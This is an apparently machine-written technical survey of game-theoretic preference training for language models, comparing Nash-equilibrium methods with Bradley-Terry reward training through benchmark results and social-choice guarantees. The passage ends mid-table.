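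In the last task, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the run below a limit. SPO learned to do this consistently, while the reward-model method often failed. But the reward model scored each moment separately, so it couldn't represent well a limit that applied only near the end. A language model's reward model scores the whole response, so this advantage of SPO probably wouldn't carry over to language models.

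## Later methods and how they compare with reward-based training

Researchers have since improved both the preference model in Nash-MD and the algorithm that trains a policy against it. Models trained with the newer methods score far higher on standard benchmarks than they did before this training. But similar gains appear when the judge is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether the game itself helps.

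### One vector per response

The preference model in Nash-MD takes two responses together as input, so it must run once for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces the General Preference Model, which turns each response into a vector, a short list of numbers. It then compares two responses by simple arithmetic on their vectors, so it runs only once per response, as a reward model does.

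In the smallest version each response gets two numbers. If y has the vector (a₁, a₂) and y' has (b₁, b₂), the score of y over y' is

s(y ≻ y') = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the predicted probability is P(y ≻ y') = σ(s). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

The following vectors reproduce the twenty raters' cycle: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.10) and C = (−0.56, −0.41).

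- A over B: 1 × 1.10 − 0 × 0 = 1.10, or 75%
- B over C: 0 × (−0.41) − 1.10 × (−0.56) = 0.62, or 65%
- C over A: (−0.56) × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41, or 60%

If we draw the responses as arrows from the origin, A points right, B points up, and C points down and to the left. Each response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response's second number is 1. The formula then reduces to a₁ − b₁, and all the arrows point into the upper half of the plane, so they cannot form a cycle.

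The full model gives each response several pairs of numbers and adds up the pairs' scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough pairs, it can represent any preference matrix that has no entries of exactly 0 or 1. It fixes the length of every vector at 1 to keep training stable, which makes it somewhat less flexible. Four numbers per response are then enough to represent the twenty raters' preferences, but two fall slightly short because the log-odds of A over B exceed the other two log-odds combined.

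*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests the General Preference Model on four datasets of constructed cycles. It predicted every comparison correctly in all four, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. Any ranking gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong, so a reward model tested on all three comparisons in a three-way cycle could score at most 67%. Each dataset repeats one cycle of criteria, so the result shows only that the General Preference Model can learn a very regular cycle.

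The model also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses. Average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model, using the best of four vector sizes in each case. A single pair of responses cannot form a cycle, so these gains probably come from the model's greater flexibility.

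### Putting the ranking back

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the General Preference Model, with two numbers per response, cannot represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. The fourth response would need the others to lie within half a turn anticlockwise from it, but responses within a single half-turn always form a ranking. Longer vectors help, but for any fixed length, some cycle is too complicated for the model to represent along with a response that beats everything in it. That response is the Condorcet winner, so a judge that cannot represent it gives the game the wrong solution.

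Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward:

s(y ≻ y') = r(y) − r(y') + cyclic part

HodgeRank makes the same split, but here a neural network learns both parts. A response with a high enough reward can now beat every member of a cycle. The two parts still overlap in practice. A clean split requires the vectors to average zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part also held some of the ranking.

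Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid on constructed sets of four responses, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, then to 100%. A judge that knows the best response but guesses about the other three would score 75%, and the hybrid reached that level sooner than the General Preference Model. The gains were small on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the best of four responses. The hybrid scored 57.6% against 56.4% for the best alternative with a small base model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with a larger one.

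They also changed the judge during policy training, giving the ranking part a weight of 1 + λ/√t in round t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − λ/√t. With their setting of λ = 1, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, and it never reaches its full weight of 1. This schedule reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.0% for fixed weights. These figures, like most of those below, are length-controlled win rates, which use a regression to adjust for differences in answer length.

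*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage over a scalar reward. For each prompt, the method samples eight responses and scores each against the others, separately for each of three pairs of numbers in the vectors. It then rescales the three sets of scores to the same spread before adding them, so that the policy cannot get a high total just by exploiting one quality, such as length. If a single dimension starts to dominate, a controller lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

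Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a 56.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The same reinforcement learning algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward reached 41.9%, and its answers were about 18% longer.

The ability to represent cycles probably does not explain the method's gains. A single pair of numbers can already represent a cycle, but the method scored only 44.2% with one pair. It scored 52.3% with three pairs and one shared rescaling, and about 52.8% with separate rescaling but no controller. Separate rescaling also changes the game, because it can reward a response that loses to the rest of the group according to the judge. The method is therefore not guaranteed to reach the von Neumann winner.

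### What each solver changed

Other researchers kept the preference game and changed how the policy approaches its equilibrium. Two methods from 2024 apply the Hedge update to language models. Self-Play Preference Optimization for language models (SPPO), which is easy to confuse with SPO, does it by regression. It samples responses from the current policy, estimates each one's win rate against the others, and trains the new policy so that

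log(π_new(y)/π(y)) ≈ η · (win rate of y − ½)

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) aims for the same kind of step but fits it with a logistic loss. For both methods, the guarantee applies only to the average of all the policies.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO, 2024) avoids estimating win rates. It draws two responses from the current policy, uses the judge to pick the winner, and applies a squared loss like IPO's. On average, these results give the correct update, provided both responses come from the current policy. INPO also penalises departures from the reference policy, so the latest policy can converge, though to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original game.

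Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) reduces the circling by taking a trial step and measuring win rates against the resulting policy. It then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates to take the real step. For the twenty raters with no penalty, an ordinary first step of size 1 moves the policy slightly away from the equilibrium, while the extragradient step moves it closer, lowering the divergence from 0.0690 to 0.0683.

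With a penalty, EGPO's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For the unpenalised game, EGPO needs on the order of 1/ε steps to get within ε of the equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² for SPO and SPPO. Ignoring constants, an error of one percentage point takes 100 steps instead of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues also rewrite each update as a single gradient step. Earlier methods assume that each round finds the exact minimum of a loss, so errors build up when developers stop after a few gradient steps.

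*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes the influence of the original reference policy. The method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. With τ = 0.1 and an even starting policy, the first solution for the twenty raters is 41% A, 22% B and 37% C. The second is about 40%, 16% and 44%, and the third is about 35%, 15% and 51%. Later solutions approach 30%, 20% and 50%.

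Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's latest policy converges to the unpenalised equilibrium, assuming that some equilibrium gives every available response a positive probability. That assumption is false whenever there is a Condorcet winner. In a test with three responses in a preference cycle, repeated DPO, repeated IPO and SPPO all moved away from the equilibrium, INPO settled at a different point, and COMAL reached it.

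*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy against several opponents at once, usually earlier versions of itself. The update uses the policy's average win rate against them, which equals its win rate against one opponent that picks among them at random. The method therefore mainly changes who the opponent is. If all the players are identical, the update is exactly Hedge.

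| Method | Opponent | Update | What converges | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Current policy | Regression on win rates | Average policy, unpenalised game | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judged by GPT-4 Turbo: from 23% to 43% |
| DNO | Current policy | Logistic fit to win rates; DPO in practice | Average policy, unpenalised game (theoretical version) | 7B model: 33% against GPT-4 Turbo |
| INPO | Current policy | IPO-style step with a pull to the reference | Latest policy, penalised game | Llama-3-8B: 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
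| EGPO | Trial policy one step ahead | Repeats the step using the trial policy's win rates | Latest policy, both games | Beat its baselines, judged by the preference used in training |
| COMAL | Current policy | Solves the penalised game, then moves the reference | Latest policy, unpenalised game | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judged by its training judge: over 60% against every rival method |
| Multiplayer | Several policies | Averages over opponents | Average policy, unpenalised game | Beat earlier game-based methods at following instructions |

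All these guarantees depend on the policy trying enough different responses. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the difficulty of learning in standard iterative training can grow exponentially with 1/τ, because policy updates alone may not explore enough. They add a separate incentive to explore. This matters because the equilibrium can differ much from Borda's rule only when the penalty is weak (small τ).

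### An independent test of DNO

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first independent reimplementation of the practical version of DNO. They ran the experiments in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, using about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts split into three rounds.

In each round, the current model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. Responses rated at least 5 became winners, and responses rated at least two points lower became losers. A one-point gap was enough when the current model's response beat GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly. The model then trained on these pairs and some from earlier rounds, using the ordinary DPO loss.

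The practical version of DNO repeats DPO on fresh responses, with a particular way of choosing pairs. GPT-4o gave each response one score, so the pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle.

GPT-4o also judged the final comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent was GPT-4o itself:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 31.7% | 2,237 |
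| After supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 2,417 |
| After DPO on existing responses | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| After DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| After DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 |
| After DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for comparison | 41.4% | 1,873 |

Mistral improved from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers became more than five times as long. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO, which collects new comparisons throughout training. Both scored lower than the starting model, but the researchers had done little tuning on them, so they draw no conclusion about either method.

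When a larger open-weight model from the student's own family replaced GPT-4o as the rater, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral kept 82%. A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors and required about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% |
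| Without GPT-4o's responses | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs won by GPT-4o's response | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Without GPT-4o's responses, DNO scored about the same as DPO on existing data. The stronger model's responses may therefore account for much of the advantage, although the two runs differed in other ways. Varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven changed the score by only 2.1 points.

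These differences are less certain than they look. Each configuration ran once, and another version of the pipeline with the same two-point margin scored 37.7% instead of 43.9%, so implementation details and chance can apparently affect the score as much as the components being tested. The unadjusted win rates barely changed in most cases. Full DNO produced the longest answers in the table, so much of its lead depends on the length adjustment.

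Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences. They also did not test the average of the policies, to which the equilibrium guarantee applies.

### How much of the gain comes from the game

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports the most useful comparison, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds with both kinds of judge. The training used SPPO and a variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces win rates with log-odds. GPO has a slightly different equilibrium, which for the twenty raters is 29% A, 19% B and 52% C. Before this training, the model scored 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

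| Judge size and solver | Bradley-Terry judge | General Preference Model | Average length, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.0% | 36.1% | 2,136 and 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.2% | 37.7% | 2,151 and 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% | 1,948 and 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% | 1,969 and 3,249 |

The Bradley-Terry judge did better in all four settings when win rates were adjusted for length. The General Preference Model led by 0.7 to 4.1 points on unadjusted win rate, which the paper emphasises, but its models also wrote longer answers.

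With a Bradley-Terry judge, the highest-scoring response is the Condorcet winner, so maximising the reward and solving the unpenalised game give the same answer. The rise from 23% to about 42% was therefore not caused by handling cycles. Fresh responses and repeated rounds are a more likely cause, and earlier work that Tsai and colleagues review also found that training on the model's own current responses was decisive. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a game, did as well, reaching 44.7% from the same starting model.

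COMAL's language model experiment looks like a better test, because its judge averaged two Bradley-Terry models to imitate disagreement among people. But this judge cannot produce a majority cycle either. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two responses' scores under the two models. The first response wins on average when

σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1

which happens exactly when d₁ + d₂ > 0. The majority's choice always goes to the response with the higher total score, and totals form a ranking. The unpenalised game thus has the same solution as maximising the sum of the two rewards. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the judge's verdicts could still rank responses differently, as it did with D, E and F, so the game might have some advantage. It would not come from handling cycles.

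The same judge also scored the final models. By its verdicts, COMAL beat repeated IPO in 60% of comparisons on Llama and 57% on Qwen2.5-7B. When GPT-4 judged instead, repeated IPO was ahead on three of the four benchmark scores:

| Benchmark and base model | Repeated IPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Llama | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen | 42.9 | 42.2 |
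| Arena-Hard, Qwen | 64.5 | 63.0 |

Liu and colleagues note that these benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimizes for. In their results, the ranking depended on the opponent. One round of IPO beat the starting model 93% of the time, slightly more often than COMAL did, but lost to COMAL in 78% of comparisons. Even so, COMAL's margin over repeated IPO is hard to attribute to the solver alone, because Liu and colleagues also strengthened the KL penalty partway through COMAL's training on Llama.

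Judges can favour a model for reasons unrelated to quality. In the DNO study, GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, and served as both opponent and final judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. They also cite an attack in which one fixed, meaningless response achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

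To isolate the effect of the game-theoretic objective, researchers would need a judge whose preferences are known to form cycles among the responses the policy writes. They would train one policy on that judge's win rates and another on a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to its verdicts, keeping the samples, number of rounds and KL penalty the same. A different judge would then compare each policy with several opponents. None of the experiments here meets all these conditions.

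It is also unclear whether any leading lab has used a game-based method in a released model. Wu and colleagues, citing papers from 2022 and 2023, name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as systems developed with Bradley-Terry pipelines, but they name no comparable system trained with a preference game.

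## Which voting guarantees each method keeps

Voting theorists judge a rule by the properties it guarantees for any set of votes, and preference optimization methods can be judged the same way. A Bradley-Terry reward can fail to give the highest score to the response that most raters rank first, and the response it scores highest can change when one answer appears in several wordings. The von Neumann winner avoids both problems, but adding a new option can make it start giving a losing response. Unless stated otherwise, these results assume an exact preference matrix and no KL penalty.

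### Majority winners

A rule is majority consistent if it always selects the response that more than half of the raters rank first, when there is one. Such a response beats every other by at least that majority, so it is a Condorcet winner. Any rule that always selects Condorcet winners is therefore majority consistent.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tried this with favourite colours in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Two of their five imaginary raters rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. These are the same preferences as in the earlier example with G, H and K. A majority of raters put blue first, but red gets 7 Borda points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, because nobody ranks red last.

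They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population, each with a random rater choosing between two random colours. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model, to name a favourite colour. One copy learned from a Bradley-Terry reward, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another by SPO, the self-play method. They repeated the experiment without green, and again with three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle.

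| Raters' preferences | Model trained on a reward | Model trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours, majority for blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three colours in a cycle | Green, always | About a third each |

Every rater prefers red to green, yet adding green changed the colour with the highest reward from blue to red. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so the reward-trained model's preference for green was arbitrary.

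The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple setting, with one-word answers to a fixed question. SPO took its win rates from a table of the comparisons, so it didn't depend on a learned preference model. The cyclic condition is the weakest test because two training choices pushed the self-play model toward equal thirds, which is also the equilibrium. The researchers gave the model a bonus for varied answers, and they filled a tenth of each training batch with an even mix of the colours. A cycle with an uneven equilibrium, like the 30-20-50 mixture for the twenty raters, would have been more convincing.

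Whether blue is the right answer is also debatable. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, Borda's rule favours the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and its critics reply that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Red is the compromise here, while majority consistency requires blue because three raters put it first.

A reward model can also pass this test. If developers replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, the scores follow Copeland's rule, according to Halpern and colleagues. Blue then comes first because it beats two colours, while red beats one and green none. So the failure comes from adding up the sizes of the majorities, and giving each response a single score doesn't make it inevitable.

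In practice, reward models can fail an even weaker test, unanimity, which requires ranking one response above another when every rater prefers it. Bradley-Terry scores pass this test if each response's score can be set freely, because the preferred response also does at least as well against any third response. But a real reward model computes its scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward function linear in fixed features can rank a pair in the opposite order to every rater.

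Suppose a reward model's only feature is length. A thorough answer has length 10, a correct short answer has length 0, and a short answer with an added mistake has length 1. Everyone prefers them in that order. The best fit gives longer answers higher rewards because this matches both comparisons involving the thorough answer, but it also scores the mistaken answer above the correct short one. Real reward models have far richer features, so this error is less likely, but fitting one comparison can still conflict with fitting the rest.

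### Duplicated responses

A language model can phrase the same advice in many ways. Suppose the candidate replies to the jobless user include several copies of C, the list of practical steps, and the twenty raters judge every pair equally often. Raters who see two copies choose between them at random.

| Copies of C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Average win rate of each C | Highest reward |
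|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.450 | 0.475 | A |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.483 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 0.4875 | 0.550 | 0.4875 | B |

With three copies of C, B replaces A as the response with the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind and 75% of them prefer A to B. B gains because it beats C and is now compared with it three times as often. A also loses first place when A itself is copied. With four copies of A and one of C, C has the highest reward. In this cycle, adding copies of a response helps whichever response beats it.

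The equilibrium stays at 30% A, 20% B and 50% for the copies of C combined. The policy can divide that 50% among the copies in any way, because an opponent does equally well against each of them.

This problem also arises because the Bradley-Terry reward depends on which pairs raters see. Splitting C's share among three wordings changes the ranking if a dataset counts each wording as a separate candidate, but not if developers draw pairs in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

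Developers can merge exact copies, but rewordings are harder to recognise. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two candidates' weights. Three copies of C share one region, so together they count no more than a single copy would. The method still needs a definition of the distance between responses, and that definition can decide the winner. If C's region were three times as large as A's or B's, B would come first again.

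Near-copies can also change the equilibrium, however similar they are. Suppose 11 of the 20 raters slightly prefer C′, a reworded version of C, to the original, and everyone ranks the two next to each other. The equilibrium then gives C′ all of C's 50% share and leaves C with nothing. This is fairly harmless, since users still get practical steps half the time.

### Two conditions that only maximal lotteries meet

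Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that two consistency conditions single out maximal lotteries, also called von Neumann winners.

The first guarantee is population-consistency, which means that if two separate groups of raters would each choose the same policy, the combined group should choose it too. A von Neumann winner satisfies this because win rates in the combined group are averages of those in the two groups, so a policy that wins at least half the time in each group also does so overall. Borda's rule satisfies it too, because a policy's points in the combined group are the sum of its points in the two groups.

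The second, composition-consistency, concerns variants, which are responses that every rater ranks next to one another. Adding variants of one response must not change the probabilities of the others. The variants must also split their combined probability in the same proportions the rule would use if they were the only options. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, a rule gives a and b half each, and would choose b over its variant b′ two-thirds of the time. With all three available, it must give a one half, b one third and b′ one sixth. These numbers only illustrate the condition. If two-thirds of raters preferred b to b′, the von Neumann winner would never choose b′.

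Other rules can satisfy either condition alone. Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and returns that rater's favourite, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing every margin before solving the game satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. For the twenty raters, cubing changes the mixture to 17% A, 5% B and 78% C.

The theorem also requires some technical conditions, such as that a tiny group of raters can only break ties, and it assumes an unlimited supply of possible responses. Brandl and Brandt show that with any finite number of responses from four up, slightly different rules can satisfy both conditions, though these rules still select approximately maximal lotteries.

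A rule that picks winners without randomising, even one that allows ties, cannot satisfy both conditions. Nor can it combine population-consistency with always choosing the Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* therefore presents maximal lotteries as one way to settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because they keep a defining property of each side's approach.

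Developers lose population-consistency if they reduce judgements to majority verdicts before solving the game. For example, in a second group as large as the first, 55% might prefer B to A, 55% might prefer C to B, and 80% might prefer A to C. This cycle runs opposite to that of the twenty raters. The game gives equal thirds for either group if it uses only the verdicts. But in the combined group, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so the game gives A every time. If the game uses the full margins, the two groups get different mixtures, so the condition doesn't apply.

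How much the equilibrium randomises in practice depends on how often cycles occur. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the equilibrium does not randomise. It also cites simulations with up to 30 candidates in which, on average, fewer than four had any chance of winning. These findings may not carry over to language models, which have far more possible responses than an election has candidates.

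### Which payoffs keep the guarantees

A Condorcet winner is unlikely among all the texts a model could write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest looking instead at the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a set of good summaries, none of which beats all the others. A method is Smith consistent if it only gives responses from the Smith set.

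Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far developers can change the game without losing such guarantees. They replace the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ is any function, and assume that no pair is tied. The last two results in the table also assume that Ψ has no jump at one half.

| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t > ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |
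| Also mixes responses when there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |
| Only gives members of the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |

These conditions are necessary and sufficient. The first is easy to meet, since the payoff for a win only has to be at least the payoff for a tie, and the payoff for a loss has to be lower than for a tie. The proof uses only the payoffs in the Condorcet winner's comparisons. A player who always gives the winner never gets less than the tie payoff, while any policy that sometimes gives something else gets less than the tie payoff against that player. A preference model can therefore be wrong about every other pair and still lead to the right answer. A Bradley-Terry reward doesn't have this protection, because red's easy win over green was enough to put red ahead of blue.

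Smith consistency also requires that a win raise the payoff above that of a tie by as much as the corresponding loss lowers it. Plain win rates and log-odds meet this condition, but squared win rates do not. Suppose three responses form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, another three do the same, and every response in the first group beats every response in the second with 51%. With squared win rates as the payoff, the equilibrium selects responses from the second group 23% of the time, although none of them belongs to the Smith set.

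Position bias in a preference model can break the balance, because the probabilities for the two orders of a pair may then not add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this sum. Averaging the verdicts from both orders fixes the problem, and the General Preference Model avoids it by design.

Smith consistency is a weak guarantee when the Smith set is large. For the judge who ranks ten responses consistently except for preferring the last to the first, the Smith set contains all ten, so the guarantee excludes none of them. If all the majorities are equal, the equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of the first, second and last responses, even though the last one loses to eight of the other nine.

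### Matching the spread of opinion

Both methods can train a model to give a narrow majority's preferred response every time, so Shi and colleagues consider a different goal, preference matching. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the model would give that response 51% of the time and the other 49%. With more than two responses, and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, preference matching gives each response y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is its Bradley-Terry reward.

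They prove that no smooth Ψ can guarantee this, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. The difficulty is that a payoff based on two responses carries no information about how many others there are. If the payoff formula may include n, the number of possible responses, there is a solution. Let π* be the target, and let a player who gives y against y' receive −π*(y')/π*(y) if the responses differ and n − 1 if they are the same. Against any y', the target policy then gets

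−(n − 1) · π*(y') + (n − 1) · π*(y') = 0

so no opponent can gain by favouring one response over another. But n is enormous and unknown for a language model, which makes this formula useless in practice.

Reward-based training can reach the target more easily. With a uniform reference policy and a KL penalty of τ = 1, its solution gives each response y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). Shi and colleagues cite a modified form of RLHF designed to match preferences. They say nobody yet knows what the right target would be for populations that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, such as the twenty raters.

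### Adding an option

The main drawback of the game-theoretic rule is that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to win. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a rule regular if this never happens, and they show with three voters that maximal lotteries are not regular. Two of the voters prefer a₁ to a₂, so a₂ has no chance of winning. Adding a third option, a₃, creates a cycle in which each option beats the next by two votes to one. The maximal lottery then gives each option a probability of 1/3, up from 0 for a₂.

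The twenty raters show the same effect. If A and B are the only replies, the equilibrium always gives A. Once C is available, B's share rises from 0 to 20% because B beats C, although 75% of raters still prefer A to B.

Random dictatorship is regular, meaning that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, because the new option can only take first places away from the others. With A and B alone, it chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Adding C changes this to 40% A, 25% B and 35% C. A Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty is not regular. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues added green, red went from being chosen almost never to almost always.

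Maximal lotteries satisfy only a limited form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) both make the common claim that maximal lotteries satisfy the principle, relying on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt about how a group compares two lotteries. If both lotteries contain only A and B, the comparison depends only on opinions about A and B, even if C is also available. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A and B keep their chances of being selected when C is added.

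The colour experiment could not reveal the difference, because blue was the Condorcet winner with or without green. Removing a colour from the cyclic condition would have revealed it, because one of the two remaining colours would then beat the other by two to one, and their shares would change from a third each to 100% and 0%.

Other researchers say that RLHF satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that these researchers mean a different property, due to Duncan Luce, in which the ratio between two responses' probabilities stays the same whatever else is available. A policy trained on fixed scores has Luce's property, but the property can be undesirable. If a model says "dog" half the time and "cat" half the time, and "feline" becomes available with the same score and reference probability as "cat", the ratio of "dog" to "cat" stays at one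 to one, and the probability of "dog" falls from a half to a third just because a synonym for "cat" was added.

### Strategic raters

Raters can also manipulate both methods by misreporting their preferences. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a classic result that only random dictatorships ensure that no voter can gain by misreporting, while never choosing an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative.

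Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under both methods. If one of the eight raters who rank A over B over C pretends to rank B over C over A, the equilibrium changes from 30% A, 20% B and 50% C to 30%, 30% and 40%. A tenth of the replies move from this rater's last choice to their second. Under the Bradley-Terry reward, if the five raters who rank B over C over A all claimed to prefer C to B, C would have 24 Borda points to A's 23, and the model would always give their second choice instead of their last. Paid annotators have little reason to misreport, but organised groups of users might.

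## How well each method serves average users and minorities

A comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Fifteen people with a slight preference can therefore outvote five who care a lot. In one mathematical model of this problem, where each user provides one comparison, no method limits the average user's loss better than game-theoretic training, while reward-based training can do far worse. Neither method protects minorities, since both can give a 51% majority its preferred response every time.

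### Utility and distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers y to y' with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y')))

where u is that user's utility. The number β (unrelated to the mixing weight in Nash-MD) controls how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user picks a perfect response over a useless one 99% of the time, but picks a response that is better by 0.1 only 62% of the time. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but their utilities can differ completely, so one set of scores may not fit the whole population.

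A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. With unlimited comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the following:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | At β = 5 | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (RLHF and DPO) | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | 3.5 to 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
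| Game-theoretic (NLHF) | About β/2 for large β | 2.5 | The same as without a limit |

The bounds get worse as β rises and raters become more consistent, because random variation in people's choices is the only evidence of how strongly they feel. If someone always picks the better response, their choices don't show whether it was slightly or vastly better.

### The best any method can do

The 2.5 comes from an example in which β = 5 and about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one response, L, and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from L and 0.1 from every other response. L wins 99% of its comparisons in the first group and 38% in the second, or 50% overall. The other responses all tie with one another, so every entry in the preference matrix is one half.

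L gives an average utility of about 0.20, and every other response gives 0.08. But if each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses whichever response is L, so no method can do better than guess. With many responses to choose from, it will almost never guess L, and users get about 2.5 times less than they could have had. The exact ratio here is 2.48. It approaches 2.53 as the second group's utility shrinks toward zero and the group sizes adjust to keep the tie. For any β, the limit is

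(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The loss occurs because the logistic function flattens out. The first group's utility gap is ten times as large as the second group's, but its margin is only four times as large (0.49 versus 0.12).

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect that the same people keep choosing L. But the limit still applies to any rule that avoids responses that lose to all the others, including both methods in the table.

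The game-theoretic method achieves this limit, and the proof is short. At β = 5, the margin of one policy over another is never more than

1.25 · U(first policy) − 0.493 · U(second policy)

where U is average utility. The equilibrium policy has a margin of at least zero against every rival, including the policy that is best for the average user. So 1.25 times its utility is at least 0.493 times the best possible utility, and the ratio is at most 2.53. A KL limit doesn't affect the argument, because the best policy within the limit is still one of the rivals.

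A reward model compares responses only by their average win rates. The proof for RLHF therefore has to apply the inequality twice, once to the response with the highest reward and once to the best response, which squares the bound, giving 6.4.

### How a single reward can do much worse

A KL limit can make matters worse for RLHF, because the policy may have to choose between responses that the reward model ranks badly. Suppose there are three responses, again with β = 5:

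| Users | Utility of Q | Utility of R | Utility of S |
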